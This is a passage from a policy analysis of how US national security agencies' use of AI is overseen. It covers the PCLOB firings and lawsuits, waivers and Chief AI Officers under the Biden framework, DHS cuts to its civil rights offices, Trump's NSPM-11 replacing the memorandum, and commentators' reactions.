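LeBlanc and Felten sued, but Franklin did not, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings were unlawful and ordered the board to reinstate the two. The law does not expressly protect members from removal, but Walton held that Congress had implied such protection by making the board independent. The D.C. Circuit's order in *LeBlanc* (2025) suspended that ruling on 1 July. The appeals judges thought the government would probably win, because the president can remove officers of this rank unless a statute clearly provides otherwise.

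A group of legislators filed a brief supporting the fired members (Members of Congress, 2025). The appeals court then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered *Slaughter*, a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the justices sided with Trump, ruling that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reported.

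The board's case was still open in November, when James urged the appeals court to side with the members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Four days later, a panel of that court considered Trump's removal of members from two little-known boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

Even a victory might not revive the board. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could have stayed only until January 2026. If LeBlanc returned and no one else were appointed, PCLOB would have two members and still lack a quorum.

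Meanwhile, PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a 2026 staff report that called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats, and another that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacking in "rigor and clarity". The FBI report is evidence that the staff can still criticise an agency. But Williams is the only member whose activities appear on the page, so there is no sign of a colleague who might disagree with her or press for a different investigation.

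The firings expose a gap in Patel and Toomey's design. They recommended six-year terms and full-time posts, which might have reduced vacancies, but did not propose any protection against removal. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not effectively protect the members of a board within the executive branch, so a president could fire the members of an AI authority as easily as those of PCLOB.

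This strengthens the case for Deeks's joint committee, because its staff would work for Congress and the president could not dismiss them. But the staff would need the agencies to tell them which systems exist. A board with the access Patel and Toomey described could find out more on its own, but only while the president left its members in place.

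## Whether agencies could oversee themselves

No outside body could stop a system, so the safeguards for national security AI depended on officials inside each agency. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required these officials to run some checks on high-impact AI before an agency used it and others for as long as it ran.

### The checks on a high-impact system

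An agency's first step was a written risk assessment. Each agency was to set out in its own policies who would assess the risks, so the office that wanted a tool could in principle write the case for using it. An agency that could not see the training data for a company's tool had to get a description of the data from the company.

Next, the agency had to test the system in realistic conditions and was not supposed to use it if it failed. The White House encouraged pilots and limited releases for the last stage of testing. An airport screening tool, for example, might run at one terminal before running at all of them.

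Someone who had not worked directly on developing the system also had to evaluate it for its planned use and make the results available to the agency's AI Governance Board. This was the main protection against developers judging their own work. But agencies had to arrange this evaluation only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could work for the same agency.

The board brought together senior officials from at least eight areas: information technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, acquisition, budget, law, and the agency's main mission. It had to meet as often as necessary to check that AI was performing as intended. It also had to remove barriers to using AI where appropriate. Agencies needed a process for senior leaders to approve the riskiest uses, but the framework did not say that a system needed the board's approval.

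Privacy and civil liberties officers, or officials with similar jobs, oversaw each agency's use of AI. The framework suggested that they advise the agency's leaders and review incidents of misuse. They could report misuse up to the national security adviser, but the framework did not give them the power to halt an AI system.

The framework required agencies to give people who operated AI systems a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses within the agency. Agencies also had to update their whistleblower protections, "as appropriate", so that anyone using AI in a national security system could take concerns about rights or safety to the oversight officials. The framework did not mention taking such concerns to Congress.

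### The Chief AI Officer's several jobs

Many of these checks depended on the Chief AI Officer, who was also supposed to find good uses for AI, remove barriers to it, and advocate its benefits inside the agency and to the public. The officer oversaw compliance with the safeguards, carried out risk assessments where necessary, and chaired the governance board or chose its chair. Only the officer could grant waivers. The framework even suggested the officer as a possible independent reviewer.

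One person could therefore urge an office to adopt a tool, evaluate it, hand the evaluation to a board they chaired, and waive a safeguard the tool had not met. An agency could divide these jobs by naming another chair and using a separate testing team, but it did not have to.

In Just Security's April 2025 podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, Joshua Geltzer, who had been legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, made a case for giving one official so much responsibility, because everyone then knows who has to answer if something goes wrong. He was discussing the officials who lead on AI in ordinary agencies, and said people in government used to call this the "one neck to squeeze" approach. It works less well in a secret programme, where few people outside the agency will find out that something has gone wrong.

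### How a waiver worked

To waive a safeguard, a Chief AI Officer had to determine in writing, from a risk assessment of the system in its context, that following the safeguard would do one of these things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"
- create "exceptionally grave damage to national security"

An agency might have used the privacy ground if, for instance, a realistic test required collecting a lot of extra personal data. The ground about agency operations was the broadest, since the agency itself would judge which operations were critical and how much delay was acceptable.

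The Chief AI Officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". The word "or" seems to have allowed a waiver without advice from a privacy officer. A privacy officer who objected could not block the waiver, because the Chief AI Officer did not need the officer's consent.

A waiver lasted up to a year, and the Chief AI Officer could revoke it at any time. The officer had to keep a central record of waivers, reconsider each one if conditions changed significantly, and decide every year whether to renew it. The framework set no limit on renewals. Waivers applied only to the risk management practices, so they could not permit a prohibited use or keep a system out of the annual inventory.

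Suppose that in January the Chief AI Officer at DHS waives realistic testing for the hypothetical watchlist tool, because a trial would delay screening during a terrorism alert. The news would spread as follows:

| Recipient | When | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Agency leadership | Immediately | The waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence |
| Secretary of Homeland Security and national security adviser | Within three days | The same details |
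| National security adviser again | In the next annual inventory | The tool's purpose, benefits and risks, how DHS manages those risks, and its place among the uses under waiver |
| Congress and PCLOB | In the next annual privacy report | The same details as the secretary, except where DHS was protecting sources and methods |
| The public | In the next annual total | One more waiver in the count, and perhaps a redacted account in the privacy report |

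The waiver would take effect without approval from the secretary or the national security adviser. The secretary could later tell the Chief AI Officer to revoke it, and the adviser could raise it with the president.

The table omits the analysts who use the tool. DHS would have to train them in the tool's limitations, but the framework did not require anyone to tell them about a waiver. An analyst might trust a score of 85 without knowing that nobody had tested the tool in realistic conditions. This could go on for years if the Chief AI Officer renewed the waiver every January.

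### What the contributors expected

In the Just Security symposium, Rosen objected that intelligence agencies would be "grading" their own homework. She thought the waivers showed that the executive branch was not binding itself, because it could set the safeguards aside when national security seemed to demand it. The whistleblower protections encouraged her, but whistleblowers can report only what they notice, and she called the protections "hardly a substitute for proper oversight".

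Toomey argued that the government had repeatedly let national security agencies police themselves, and that the result was "a recipe for dangerous technologies to proliferate in secret".

Patel gave the most specific evidence. DHS already had a Privacy Office and an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties when the framework came out. She said these offices had consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling, the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' limited powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders.

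Deeks was more open to the idea that officials could check one another. She wrote that the governance boards and a coordination group of Chief AI Officers from different agencies might be enough to make officials justify their decisions, though she still wanted Congress involved. She also wanted a high bar for waiving National Security Council review, which the framework did not include. The bar for waiving the framework's own safeguards was not obviously high, given how much an agency could call critical.

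Venkatasubramanian found the framework more promising than the memorandum. He was glad that it prohibited any uses at all, and that its high-impact category resembled the one for ordinary agencies. He remained sceptical that national security agencies would use AI responsibly, but thought the two documents protected people more than the law required. He said it was too early to tell whether the exceptions would be rare cases or large loopholes.

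The framework addressed some of Patel's complaints. It required department heads to ensure that oversight officials had enough information, expertise and training, as well as "adequate funding", and those officials reported directly to the agency's leaders. But it did not specify how much funding was adequate, and Patel wanted a firmer commitment, such as assigning some of the agencies' new AI specialists to oversight. Direct access to the head of an agency also does little for an oversight office if the head does not want it to succeed.

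### The Homeland Security offices

DHS soon moved to cut back its own internal oversight. On 21 March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, the department told nearly all the staff of three oversight offices that it was abolishing their jobs, according to WOLA's *Denouncing into the Void*. One was the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which Patel had named. The others were the ombudsman offices for immigration detention and immigration services. The Privacy Office, which Patel had also named, was not among the three.

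Bustillo (2025) reported that two Democratic senators, Gary Peters and Dick Durbin, had warned the department the week before that the law required the civil rights office to exist. Former staff told ProPublica that the department had already been winding down their work. It had deleted dozens of investigative memos from its website, put the eight-person racial equity team on leave, and cut the travel budget for checking detention centres to $1.

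Three advocacy groups sued. In May the government told the court that it would rebuild the offices with far fewer people (Bloomberg Government, *Homeland Oversight Teams to Return with Tiny Staff in Trump Plan*, 2025). In July the judge refused to halt the cuts, ruling the request moot, and in March 2026 declined to reconsider, according to Democracy Forward, which represents the groups. By then the civil rights office had about 40 people, down from 147 in January 2025, and the detention ombudsman had 5, down from 118. The Guardian found these figures in court filings, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* timeline.

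Although the cuts were not about AI, they show how little the framework protected oversight offices. The framework, including its duty to fund oversight adequately, was in force throughout. DHS dismissed most of its civil rights staff a month before the 22 April 2025 deadline for agencies to begin the safeguards for high-impact AI. A department could still formally comply, because the framework required officials responsible for civil liberties but did not say how many.

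This supports Patel's point about leadership support more than her view that the offices had always failed. Before the cuts, the civil rights office had investigated complaints and published dozens of memos about them. An internal office can apparently find problems and tell the public about them while its leaders allow it to, but the leaders can stop it, much as the president disabled PCLOB by firing its members.

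Rosen and Toomey's claims about waivers are much harder to test. It is unclear whether any agency published a waiver total or a list of the categories it had added. The totals were due every year and the safeguards began in April 2025, so agencies should have published at least one round before Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Even a published total would not show whether the waivers were justified.

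### Waiting for the new administration

Patel had ended her symposium comments by saying that nobody could be certain the rules would remain in force under a new administration, an uncertainty she called "the elephant in the room." Pugh also noted that people had already called for a Republican president to repeal Biden's AI policies.

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day back in office and soon ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. When Rosen hosted the Just Security podcast with Geltzer about three months later, the memorandum was still in place. Geltzer said people were in "wait and see" mode about national security. He saw a lot of continuity in M-25-21, the rules Trump's OMB had just issued for ordinary agencies. They kept Chief AI Officers, testing before use, and stronger safeguards for high-impact AI, but put less emphasis on equity and diversity.

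Geltzer also argued that safeguards can speed up adoption, because officials are more comfortable trying a new tool if they have a standard to check it against. Rosen pointed out that the new OMB rules again exempted national security and suggested that national security agencies should perhaps follow much of the guidance anyway.

### NSPM-11

The review left the memorandum in place for another year. Then, on 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The text does not name the framework, but officials had written the framework to carry out a section of Biden's memorandum, so "associated guidance" is hard to read as excluding it. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers the guidance that individual agencies wrote under the framework.

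In NSPM-11, the White House gave two main reasons: earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and had let the government become dependent on single vendors. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, added that Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Neither document gives an example of a safeguard that delayed a useful tool. The complaint about ideology may refer to passages such as the framework's instruction that Chief AI Officers promote "equity and inclusion".

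In NSPM-11, Trump forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". He makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these rules and protecting civil liberties, and he calls for rigorous testing of AI systems. But the memorandum doesn't list high-impact uses, require an annual inventory, or give a role to Chief AI Officers, governance boards or privacy officers. Privacy officers still have the duties Congress gave them, but Trump no longer instructs them to describe AI waivers in their reports.

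NSPM-11 also allows waivers, but they let an agency keep a supplier instead of releasing it from a safeguard, as waivers did under Biden's rules. Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. An agency's head can make an exception for up to a year, and must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

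The background to this was a dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Deeks hoped that companies would help restrain the government. Anthropic tried, but other companies may now be less willing to do so because they could lose their contracts.

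### Reactions to the replacement

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that agencies had lost concrete rules and received little guidance on how to protect rights without them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticised references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The wording matters for systems that screen travellers and immigrants, many of whom are not citizens.

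Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance unusually clear, but found no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce it. The ban itself contains neither, though Trump ordered a further policy that would include reporting requirements.

Others were more favourable. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical experts. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought it made sense to hold commanders and agency leaders accountable because they already have the authority. He still wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than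 change, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. He wrote that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect "institutional checks and balances".

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) even read NSPM-11 as a sign of growing caution, citing its testing requirements and limits on surveillance. This reading conflicts less with the critics' view than it seems to, because Klare compared NSPM-11 with Trump's earlier AI policies, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center compared it with the framework.

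A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Trump's order to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Gallego asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

### The policy that was due in September

Trump told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to write new governance rules. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a separate White House memorandum on cybersecurity, sets out the committee's structure. The two bodies had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy with "implementation and reporting requirements", and it had to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate.

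That last instruction could bring the rules closer to the single government-wide baseline that Patel and Toomey wanted in 2023. Ordinary agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so a policy that followed M-25-21 closely might require national security agencies to publish more than the framework did. But the words "to the extent appropriate" allow many exceptions, and a classified annex to NSPM-11 was due on the same day.

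No such policy had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Officials may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it.

Patel's warning therefore came true, though more slowly than she had feared. The rules stayed in place for more than 16 months after the change of administration, and the safeguards for high-impact AI were formally in effect for about 13 of those months. If DHS ran the watchlist tool today, it would have to follow the general principles in NSPM-11, existing privacy law, and any of its own policies still in force. But no published government-wide rule for national security AI would require the department to assess the tool's effect on travellers' rights, or to tell the White House that nobody had tested it.
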